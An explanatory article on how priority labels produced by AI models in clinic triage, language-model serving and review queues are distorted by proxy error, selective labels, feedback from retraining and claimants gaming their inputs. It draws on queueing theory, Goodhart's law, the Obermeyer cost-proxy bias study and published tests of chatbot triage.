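# Gaming of priority labels that AI models assign in queues and resource allocation

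## How a model's label becomes a place in the queue

Gaming a priority label means getting a model to treat a request as more urgent, shorter or harder than it is, so that the request goes ahead of others or gets a better resource. The label is the class or score that the model gives the request ("urgent", "routine", "0.83", "about 200 words of answer"), and it decides the request's place in a queue or its share of something scarce. Clinics use these labels to sort messages from patients. Companies that run large language models use the labels to decide which prompts to process first and whether to send a question to a cheap model or an expensive one. Content reviewers and security teams get more reports and alerts than they can read, so they work down lists ordered by a classifier.

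Models are appealing for this work mainly because they can sort a thousand messages in the time a nurse needs for one. But the evidence for a label usually comes from the person or program that wants the service. This means the label can be wrong by accident, and the people being ranked also have a reason to falsify the evidence.

### From text to service

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that her chest has felt tight since breakfast. A model receives the message, perhaps with her age and medical record, and labels it high or low priority. A scheduler, usually a short piece of code with no medical knowledge, places the message in the queue according to that label. When a clinician becomes free, she takes the next patient in the queue. The clinic may or may not find out later how urgent the case was.

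The scheduler can order requests by several rules. Under first-come-first-served, it ignores the label and uses arrival time. Under strict priority, no lower-labelled request starts while a higher-labelled one waits, and requests with the same label go in order of arrival. Under shortest-job-first, the request that will take the least time goes next. In each case the scheduler uses only the model's output. If the message was ambiguous and the model barely preferred "low" to "high", a two-valued label doesn't record that uncertainty.

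The final step, finding out whether the label was right, is the weakest in many systems. A patient with a low label may recover, give up, or go to another hospital, and the clinic's records will then show a routine message that needed nothing further, so the clinic may learn of few of its mistakes. Predictions of size are easier to check. Once a language model has finished an answer, the server can count the tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) and compare the count with the forecast, so the operator learns of nearly every mistake soon after making it.

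The target is what should determine the order of service, in this case true urgency, or how much harm a longer wait would do. Nobody can measure that when the message comes in, so the system uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the symptoms a patient mentions or a model's guess at the label a nurse would have chosen. Proxy gaming is raising one's priority label without a matching change in the target. A patient whose pain gets worse, and who writes again to say so, also moves up the queue, but this isn't gaming, because her urgency has risen along with her label.

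### Labels that clients declare and labels that models infer

A system can let the program that sends a request state how important it is, instead of reading the request to judge that. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving language models across many processors, works this way. NVIDIA's *Prioritize Requests*, a guide for operators, explains the two fields involved. The first, priority, is a soft preference. In a first-come-first-served queue, a higher number moves the request forward as if it had arrived earlier. The second, strict_priority, sets a tier, and requests in a higher tier always go ahead of lower-tier requests waiting in the same queue. NVIDIA's reference list of fields also includes one where the program can give the expected length of the answer in tokens. The router, which assigns requests to machines, uses this to estimate how much work each machine has taken on.

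There is a good case for asking the client to set a request's priority, because the client knows which requests are urgent and a classifier would have to guess. In NVIDIA's example, an AI agent with a person waiting for its reply competes for the same machines with background agents. But the number is only reliable if clients don't overstate their priority, and a client can put a 10 on background work too. This matters little when one company writes all the clients, but much more when strangers share the machines.

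In Dynamo, a priority has no effect until the operator turns on a layer that uses it, and the operator can also make the system ignore the priority fields altogether. If the operator defines a queue in the policy file without choosing an ordering rule, Dynamo serves the earliest due time first and ignores both hints. NVIDIA's *Priority Scheduling*, the documentation for an earlier release, describes a first-come-first-served default that did use the hint. In both versions, the router treats negative numbers as zero, so a client can use the field to ask for a better place than its arrival time would give it, but not a worse one.

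Self-declared priority is older than language models. *User-assigned job priority*, a documentation page for the LSF batch system, explains that users of shared computing clusters running LSF can give their jobs numbers that rank them against other people's jobs. Jobs with equal numbers are ordered by arrival. Users can later change the numbers on their own jobs, and administrators can change the number on any job.

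Alternatively, a model can infer the label from what the claimant writes. The Patchs online-consultation system does this for general practices in England when it flags messages that look urgent, and research on semantic scheduling applies the idea to language-model servers. Claimants can't enter "10" as their own priority under this approach, but they still control the text the model reads.

Some labels put urgent jobs first, while others put short jobs first because this reduces the average wait, even if nobody has judged those jobs more deserving. If a 5-minute job and a 30-minute job are waiting and the short one goes first, the waits are 0 and 5 minutes, an average of 2.5. If the long one goes first, they are 0 and 30 minutes, an average of 15. *Priority queues*, Virtamo's lecture notes on queueing theory, compares this to the office copying machine, where people usually let a colleague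 with a single page go ahead of one with a whole report.

A server that puts short jobs first needs a length predictor for language models, because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has written it. Dynamo has a built-in predictor that learns while the system runs. It forecasts the length of each reply from the length of the prompt and of earlier replies in the same session, starting from an assumed 400 tokens when it has no history. It then passes the forecast to the engine as a priority, with shorter replies ranked higher. This forecast replaces any priority the client sent, although the client's strict tier still counts in the router's own queue. NVIDIA warns operators that long replies wait longer as a result. The research scheduler TRAIL makes a similar forecast from a language model's internal activity.

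A queue can rank jobs by urgency and size together. *Queueing Systems*, an MIT lecture (Odoni 2006), gives the theorem for a single server that doesn't interrupt jobs. If each class of customer has a cost c for every minute a member spends in the system and an average service time S, the total cost is lowest when the server ranks classes by c/S, highest first. If all classes cost the same per minute, this becomes "shortest first", and if all take equally long, it becomes "most urgent first". One of Dynamo's queue policies uses a similar rule, ranking a request by one plus its priority boost, divided by the work it requires, measured in tokens. Under such a rule, a claimant can move up by making a request seem more important or smaller.

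### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies came from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, found what looked like a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held and their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates. Lending and the broad measure of money then rose sharply. The relationship for broad money broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, while the one for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, held.

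Goodhart noticed something similar in other developed countries. Relationships of this kind generally became less reliable in those years, but the one for the central bank's preferred indicator almost always failed worst. He attributes the British failure partly to the behaviour of banks that were newly free to compete. They bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed, which added to broad money without anyone earning or buying more. He put the observation in a joking footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia*, the bank's own bibliography, credits the paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

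In the 1975 wording, which Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, repeat, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people know a shorter form of it: a measure that people turn into a target "ceases to be a good measure". That version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the spread of audit in British universities. (Its "target" is a goal that someone sets for a measure, whereas the target of a priority label is the thing the measure stands for.)

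The older wording of Goodhart's law fits priority labels more exactly than the newer one, because it describes a regularity that was real until someone relied on it. A triage model learns from past messages which phrases went with urgent cases. Those phrases were informative partly because patients gained nothing from choosing one over another. Once the clinic sorts messages by the model's output, patients can gain from their choice of phrase. In Hennessy and Goodhart's formal model of this change, a statistician fits a prediction rule to honest data and publishes it, and later applicants alter their data, with some effort or expense, to get a better prediction. The more weight the rule puts on an item, the more applicants gain by altering it. Other writers have since divided the law into several variants. Every version describes a tendency and can't be used to predict how fast or how far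 a clinic's labels will decay.

### The clinic queue

A small example shows roughly how much a label is worth to the person who gets it. One clinician sees patients one at a time and never interrupts a consultation to start another. Patients arrive at random, 5.4 an hour on average. Consultations average 10 minutes, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, a few very long). Of the patients, 20% are urgent, and their consultations take as long on average as everyone else's.

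Load is the work arriving per unit of time divided by the work the system can do in that time. Here 54 minutes of work arrive every hour, so the load is 0.9. If load reaches 1, the queue grows without end, but waits become long well before that point. Odoni gives the example of an airport runway that needs 75 seconds per aircraft on average. The average wait is 69 seconds at 30 aircraft an hour and 625 seconds at 45. One per cent more traffic adds about 3% to the wait at 30 aircraft an hour and 19% at 45. A priority label matters most when the system is this crowded, and would make no difference in an empty clinic, where there is no one to overtake.

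The formulas use three quantities. The total load is r = 0.9. The load labelled high is r_high, which with perfect labels is 20% of the total, or 0.18. W0 is the average time from a new patient's arrival until the consultation in progress ends. The clinician is busy 90% of the time, and a consultation with an exponentially distributed length has on average another 10 minutes to run, however long it has already lasted, so W0 = 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes.

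Under first-come-first-served, every patient waits on average

W = W0 / (1 − r) = 9 / 0.1 = 90 minutes.

Under strict priority the averages are

W_high = W0 / (1 − r_high)

W_low = W0 / ((1 − r_high)(1 − r)).

Virtamo derives both formulas by adding up the waits a patient faces before seeing the clinician. A patient with a high label waits for the current consultation to finish, and then for the high-labelled patients already in line. The number of those patients equals their arrival rate times their average wait (Little's law), so the time needed to see them is r_high × W_high. That gives W_high = W0 + r_high × W_high, which rearranges into the first formula. A patient with a low label also waits for the low-labelled patients already in line, and for every high-labelled patient who arrives in the meantime and is seen first.

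With perfect labels, urgent patients wait 9 / 0.82, or about 11 minutes. They spend nine of those minutes waiting for the consultation already under way, often a routine one, to finish, and about two waiting for other urgent patients to be seen. Routine patients wait 9 / (0.82 × 0.1), or about 110 minutes, including roughly 20 while doctors see urgent patients who arrived after them.

| Queue rule | Urgent patients | Routine patients | Average of all patients |
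|---|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 90 min | 90 min | 90 min |
| Strict priority, perfect labels | about 11 min | about 110 min | 90 min |

The last column does not change. Of every ten patients, two save 79 minutes each and eight lose a little under 20 each, which cancels out. This follows from what Virtamo presents as Kleinrock's conservation theorem. The sum of the classes' average waits, each weighted by the class's share of the load, is the same whatever order the server works in, as long as the server keeps working while anyone waits and finishes each job it starts. When all classes take equally long on average, as they do here, the plain average wait stays fixed too. A label that carries only urgency therefore moves waiting time from some patients to others, whereas one that carries information about length can lower the average by letting the server take short jobs first.

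That is a good trade if the labels are right, because an urgent patient may be in danger after 90 minutes and most routine patients can wait another 20. It also makes a high-priority label valuable. A single routine patient who got one would wait about 11 minutes instead of 110, and the 99 minutes saved would be added to other patients' waits, spread so thinly that hardly anyone would notice.

The figures are long-run averages for a simplified queue. Virtamo notes that the analysis is hard to extend to several servers unless all classes have the same exponential distribution of service times. A real clinic also closes in the evening and loses patients who give up waiting. The example is therefore better for comparing rules or sets of labels than for predicting waits at a particular clinic.

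The 11-minute figure also depends on nothing going wrong between the message and the consulting room. The clinic may have picked a proxy that tracks something other than urgency, such as how often similar patients were seen quickly in the past. If the proxy is sound, the model will still misread some messages and leave a few urgent patients in the routine line. Patients may learn which descriptions get a high label and start using them. The queue rule can do harm even when every label is correct, because strict priority doesn't limit how long a routine patient waits.

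## Labels that measure the wrong thing

If a clinic trains its model on how quickly staff saw previous patients, the model will predict how quickly staff would see the next one. That speed depended partly on urgency, but also on who phoned twice, who wrote on a quiet morning and whom the receptionist knew. Even if the model is very accurate and every patient is honest, the clinic will therefore see patients in an order it didn't intend.

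*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In its basic setup, someone cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, so they accept every case whose M is above a cutoff. A priority queue works the same way, except that it serves those cases first instead of accepting them.

### The four variants in a queue

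Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a message's score is its true urgency plus random noise. The messages at the top are there partly because they are urgent and partly because the noise happened to favour them, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. If urgency and noise are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

expected urgency = score × (variance of urgency) / (variance of urgency + variance of noise).

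When urgency and the error in its score have equal variances, a case's expected urgency is half its score, so a case scoring 3 has an expected urgency of 1.5. Cases at the top of the queue are therefore less urgent, on average, than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four Goodhart effects because no inexact measure can avoid it.

Overstating every patient's urgency by the same factor does little harm to the order of service by itself. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, and a patient scoring 3 should still go ahead of one scoring 2. If urgency and noise both have variance 1, the first patient is actually the more urgent of the two about 69% of the time. Problems arise when staff treat the score as an absolute quantity, for instance by keeping emergency slots for "anyone at 3 or above", or when some messages are noisier than others.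 If machine translation triples the noise variance for some patients, a translated message scoring 3 has an expected urgency of only 0.75, below the 1.0 of an untranslated message scoring 2. Correcting for this would be statistically sound, but it would push patients who need a translator down the queue.

The halving rule also depends on extreme errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. If the errors are normally distributed, the proxy stays useful even at the highest scores. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score among the top scores can go with a lower value of the goal. A triage model that is usually slightly off but occasionally wildly wrong could fill the front of the queue with its worst mistakes.

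Extremal failure happens when a case scores so high that it falls outside the range where the proxy worked. Suppose a security team ranks computers by how many alerts each one produced overnight. Nearly all its past data lie between 0 and 50 alerts, and in that range more alerts meant more trouble. A computer with 10,000 alerts probably has a faulty sensor, but it goes to the top of the list. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal failure. Either the rule was always too simple and nobody noticed in the ordinary range, or the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, rates extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, which Bayes' rule can correct, as in the formula above.

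In causal failure, the operator's action breaks the link between a signal and what it is meant to measure. A clinic notices that patients who mention breathlessness tend to be urgent, so it adds a compulsory question about breathlessness to its form. Many people with colds now truthfully tick "yes". Mentioning breathlessness was informative when patients had to be worried enough to bring it up themselves, but now the form asks everyone. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind.

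Adversarial failure requires someone else with a different goal. On a platform whose reviewers read reports of violent threats first, a user who wants an insulting post removed has a reason to report it as a threat. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such people can exploit any of the other mechanisms, for example by finding the extreme inputs where a score is already unreliable. This is the only variant that amounts to gaming, and the other three can ruin a queue even when every claimant is honest.

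### Cost as a stand-in for need

An algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate extra care shows how much harm a proxy can do even when nobody manipulates it. Hospitals run "care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one such product, using its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

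The score forecast what the patient's care would cost in the coming year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. As a cost forecast, the score treated Black and White patients about equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately under these conditions will understate how ill Black patients are.

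The study's headline figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result overstates what a better label could achieve in practice, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not known in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

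| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models are fairly similar at finding expensive and ill patients, so a developer who checked only predictive accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which one to use. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

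Review by doctors corrected only a little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The software's maker, which the study does not name, then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in a trial, not in a product in use, and in 2019 the researchers and the company planned to put improvements of this kind into a later version. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*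 reports that eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings.

Researchers have since tried many other repairs. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a later review, included 58 studies. Of these, 41 dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities, and 14 only with how algorithms affect them.

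### Outcomes that nobody records

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because the hospital held diagnoses and blood tests for patients with low scores as well as high ones. Many queues record an outcome only when somebody served or investigated the case. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "labels" means recorded outcomes, not priority labels. Medical researchers have long known a closely related problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart problems from electrocardiograms, explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to examine further. Courts have the same difficulty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where nobody finds out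 whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial, one of the outcomes that risk tools for judges try to predict.

Suppose the clinic receives 200 urgent messages, and the model labels 150 of them high and 50 low. If the clinic follows up only the high-labelled messages, it will record 150 urgent cases, all correctly labelled. Its data will show no missed cases, even though the model missed a quarter of the urgent messages.

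This becomes a feedback loop when the clinic trains the next model. Suppose some of the 50 were patients having heart attacks who described the pain as indigestion. If the clinic leaves messages without a known outcome out of the training data, the new model gets no examples of such messages. If it labels them routine, which is the easy default, the new model trains on urgent messages marked "routine" and becomes more confident in the old mistake. Each round of training then makes it less likely that anyone will follow up on such a message.

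Statistical corrections exist, but they rely on assumptions that a triage queue tends to violate. They often assume that every kind of case has some chance of entering the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, because cases that people find easy to screen out never appear at all. Corrections are also difficult when staff used information that nobody wrote down, such as how a patient sounded on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of answers about whether an algorithm would have done better than the people.

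*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested the effect in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes exist only for the calls that staff decide to take further. With outcomes limited in this way, the model that imitated staff decisions performed as before, because every call has a recorded decision, while all the other methods got worse. Imitating staff is still a poor solution for a clinic, because it brings back the proxy this section began with, along with the staff's habits.

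Experts can estimate some of the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a case study in predicting neurological recovery, separates patients whose outcome is certain from those whose treatment made it impossible to observe. It tests models on the first group in the usual way, and on the second against experts' guesses at what would have happened. A clinic can address the problem more directly by reviewing a random sample of messages labelled low priority.

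The same gap exists outside medicine. When a router sends a question to a cheap language model, the operator has no evidence of how the expensive one would have answered unless they run both. Length predictors mostly avoid this problem because their forecasts are easy to check.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

Even complete records can mislead if the label changed what happened. Suppose a patient gets a high label, sees a clinician within minutes and recovers. A model that learns urgency from outcomes may treat her message as evidence that such symptoms are harmless. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions performative when they alter what they predict. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of later research, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress that this is broader than Goodhart's law, because nobody has to manipulate anything. For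 example, when a navigation app recommends the fastest road, enough drivers may take it to make it slow.

Patients may change their wording on purpose to get a higher priority. Suppose 100 messages a month contain the phrase "crushing pain" and 60 of them are urgent. The model gives the phrase a high score, patients find out, and another 100 messages with the phrase arrive about routine cases. The effect of retraining depends on where the training labels come from. If a nurse has judged each case properly, the new data show that only 60 of 200 are urgent, and the model lowers the phrase's score. That also lowers the priority of the 60 patients who used it honestly, while patients gaming the model can switch to new wording. If the clinic instead trains on who got quick service, all 200 messages count as urgent, and the model learns to treat the phrase as a sign of urgency.

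Hennessy and Goodhart calculate the initial distortion in scores when a model trained on honest data is applied to people who can alter theirs. In one version, the effort of altering a feature grows with the square of the change. Each person's score then rises by the square of the model's weight on that feature, divided by a number representing the difficulty of changing it. If the difficulty is 4, a weight of 2 raises everyone's score by one point, and a weight of 4 raises it by four. Standard techniques that shrink a model's weights therefore also reduce the distortion.

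In this version everyone's score rises by the same amount, so nobody's place in a queue would change. The clinic could subtract a constant to recover the scores that honest answers would have produced, and the patients' effort would be wasted. This works only if exaggerating is equally hard for everyone and the clinic knows how hard it is. If articulate patients find it easier, they overtake the rest, and subtracting a constant can't restore the order. For cases where these conditions don't hold, Hennessy and Goodhart propose keeping the honest training data, calculating how those people would have altered it under each candidate model, and choosing the model that predicts best on the altered data. Unlike ordinary retraining, this method accounts for people's response before it happens.

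Ordinary retraining may still settle down. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would make smaller errors when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. In general, neither property implies the other. A clinic could reach a stable model in which everyone writes "crushing pain" and the model gives the phrase little weight, although a model built on facts that are harder to invent would do better. Finding the optimal model is usually much harder, because the clinic would need to know how patients would respond to models it has never used.

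Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more encouraging result. Earlier theorems guaranteed that retraining settles only if the model's influence on the data is small. Hardt assumes that the outcome for a given input depends partly on something the model can't affect, the stable signal, and partly on the model's last prediction. Retraining then follows the rule

new score = (a × stable signal + b × old score) / (1 + d),

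where a and b are the strengths of the two influences and d is a penalty on large scores that the developer chooses. The scores converge whenever the size of b is less than 1 + d, so a big enough penalty can tame any amount of feedback. If 10% of an outcome comes from the signal and 90% from the model, retraining reaches the signal even without a penalty, though slowly: about a tenth of the initial error remains after 22 rounds.

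In the clinic, gaming would make b negative, because a higher score for a phrase attracts more routine messages that use it. With b at −1.2 and no penalty, each retraining overshoots by more than the last, and the model swings between giving the phrase a lot of weight and giving it almost none. With a penalty of 0.5, the swings die out.

In Hardt's basic model, feedback changes the absolute scores of cases but not their ranking, and a queue needs only the ranking. But the ranking is safe only if feedback is equally strong for every input, and some phrases are easier to copy than others. Suppose two phrases both have a stable signal of 1 and the penalty stays at 0.5. The phrase nobody copies settles at a score of 0.67, while the copied phrase, with b at −1.2, settles at 0.37. A patient who honestly uses the copied phrase then ranks behind an equally urgent patient who used the other one.

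These theorems hold only under certain conditions, and a clinic might not notice when it no longer meets them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates its results with real data on assigning people to job training, describes a worst case in which the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. A clinic that tested its model only on its regular patients could then see good results while the model failed for everyone else. Hardt's proofs also require every kind of case to keep appearing in the training data. A clinic that records outcomes only for high-labelled messages breaks that condition, and its model will not learn about the heart attacks that patients called indigestion, however often it is retrained.

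## How urgent cases are misclassified and what the error costs

Some urgent patients end up in the routine line even when the clinic has chosen the right target and everyone writes honestly. The message may lack the one fact that would have shown the danger, or the model may give that fact too little weight. Under-triage means labelling a case less urgent than it is, and over-triage means labelling it more urgent than it is. In a crowded queue, under-triage usually does far more harm.

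### What patients leave out

A model can judge urgency only from what the patient writes, and people seem to write less useful messages when they think a machine is reading. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to describe the symptoms of common conditions, telling some that the reader was an AI chatbot and others that it was a doctor. Those who thought they were writing to an AI gave descriptions less suitable for judging urgency. The symptoms were simulated, so the effect on frightened patients could be larger or smaller. Bartsch, writing for the University of Würzburg, reports that the researchers want developers to show users examples of good descriptions and to make the AI ask for missing details.

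The wording of a report can also affect how urgently a model treats it. Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues gave members of the public medical scenarios and had them consult chatbots, including GPT-4o. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes two participants reporting the same life-threatening headache. One called it "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that person to the emergency room. The other did not use that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. Only 43% of participants correctly decided what to do next. The models did much better when given the whole scenario directly, and Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, attributes the drop partly to incomplete messages and partly to models giving too much weight to a single term. OpenAI told Riddle that the study used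 an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since corrected some of the problems.

Rewriting a case description can change its urgency even when the writer tries to keep every fact. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 formal case descriptions in a patient's voice and told it not to add or remove anything. A doctor who checked the rewrites found that eight had changed the content or the urgency, including four in which the warning signs sounded milder.

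A nurse on the telephone would ask questions to fill such gaps, but chatbots often don't. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reveals each patient's story in stages, so the right response to an early stage is sometimes a question. For example, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" doesn't give enough information to choose a level of care. The study tested 11 models on 269 such stages, with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, and often recommended care straight away instead.

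A classifier in front of a queue is usually at a disadvantage compared with a chatbot, because it must assign a label after reading the message once. More conversation could help it considerably. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, GPT-5.2 triaged 1,000 simulated patients at the Hajj pilgrimage, and under-triage fell by 79.7% when the model could use a dialogue with the patient. However, the dialogues were synthetic, and real patients may disclose less.

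### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known test of chatbot triage, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), found serious errors in cases where the prompt contained the relevant facts. The researchers began testing OpenAI's consumer health service two days after its launch in January 2026. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, for a total of 60 short cases. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs or laboratory results.

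Each vignette then appeared in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as lack of insurance, and whether the prompt included a misleading remark about how serious the problem was ("My friend said it's nothing serious"). ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each of the 960 prompts.

Three doctors set the correct answers. In half of the vignettes they settled on a single level, and in the other half they accepted two neighbouring ones. The results for the clear half were:

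| Correct advice | Vignettes | Replies | Replies with the correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 replies (52%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, mostly by one level, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

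The 52% figure covers only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version of the asthma case, ChatGPT Health described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and found no under-triage in 128 replies. The model seems to have identified emergencies by their classic signs and to have done worse when the danger depended on how the illness was likely to progress.

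Reassuring but irrelevant facts could also stop ChatGPT Health from showing a banner for a crisis line. In one vignette, a man had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide.

The misleading remarks had a smaller effect than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In borderline cases, 8 of 240 replies (3.3%) changed level without a remark, and 32 of 240 (13.3%) did with one, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure comes from a statistical model that allows each vignette its own baseline, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6. Some remarks were false alarms instead of reassurance, and 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly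 all the changed replies stayed within the range the doctors accepted. This test doesn't show a strong tendency towards less urgent labels, though playing down symptoms may well lower a label.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested advice to individual patients. The test had no queue in which one reply could delay another, so it can't show how often a clinic's own classifier would miss an urgent message or how long the patient would then wait.

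Critics also questioned how well the test measured advice. In the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers thought four emergency vignettes were few for such a prominent claim. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations mostly made little difference, so the 960 replies amounted to far fewer than 960 separate tests. Another reviewer doubted that tidy cases written by clinicians resembled what consumers type. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete, well-organised cases probably made the task easier, but conceded that only a direct test on natural messages could settle the question.

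OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had designed the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, had given access to only a limited number of users, and was still working on safety. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, acknowledges that the test captured a single point in time and says the team will test later versions.

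### A letter or a paragraph of advice

The reviewers' worry about forced answers turned out to matter a lot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied whether the case kept its original wording or used a patient's voice, and whether the model had to pick a level or could answer in prose. Two of the same six models then converted the prose answers into levels. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers below "emergency department now" was:

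| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Prose | 50% |
| Patient's voice | One of four levels | 21% |

Each rate rests on 48 replies or fewer. On the same plain versions of these four cases, ChatGPT Health itself had under-triaged one.

The replies suggest that the 50% is not a replication of the original result. For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judging models were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded "within 24–48 hours". No reply received a less urgent score. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose answers gave advice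 that depended on information the model didn't yet have.

The effect can also go in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the original headline rate isn't a stable property of the models. They add that each format produced new replies, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in scoring.

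Prose is arguably the fairer test of a chatbot, because patients read its prose, but a priority queue needs the letter. A scheduler can't act on "today, or at once if your blood sugar is above 250", so the clinic has to decide beforehand how to turn such an answer into a label. That decision alone could determine which line many urgent patients join.

Doctors don't always agree on the correct priority letter. The physician who audited the replication did not think a patient who can still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses necessarily belongs in the emergency department. If that view is right, many of the 33 answers that the original study counted as errors were defensible advice.

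### Newer tests and the opposite mistake

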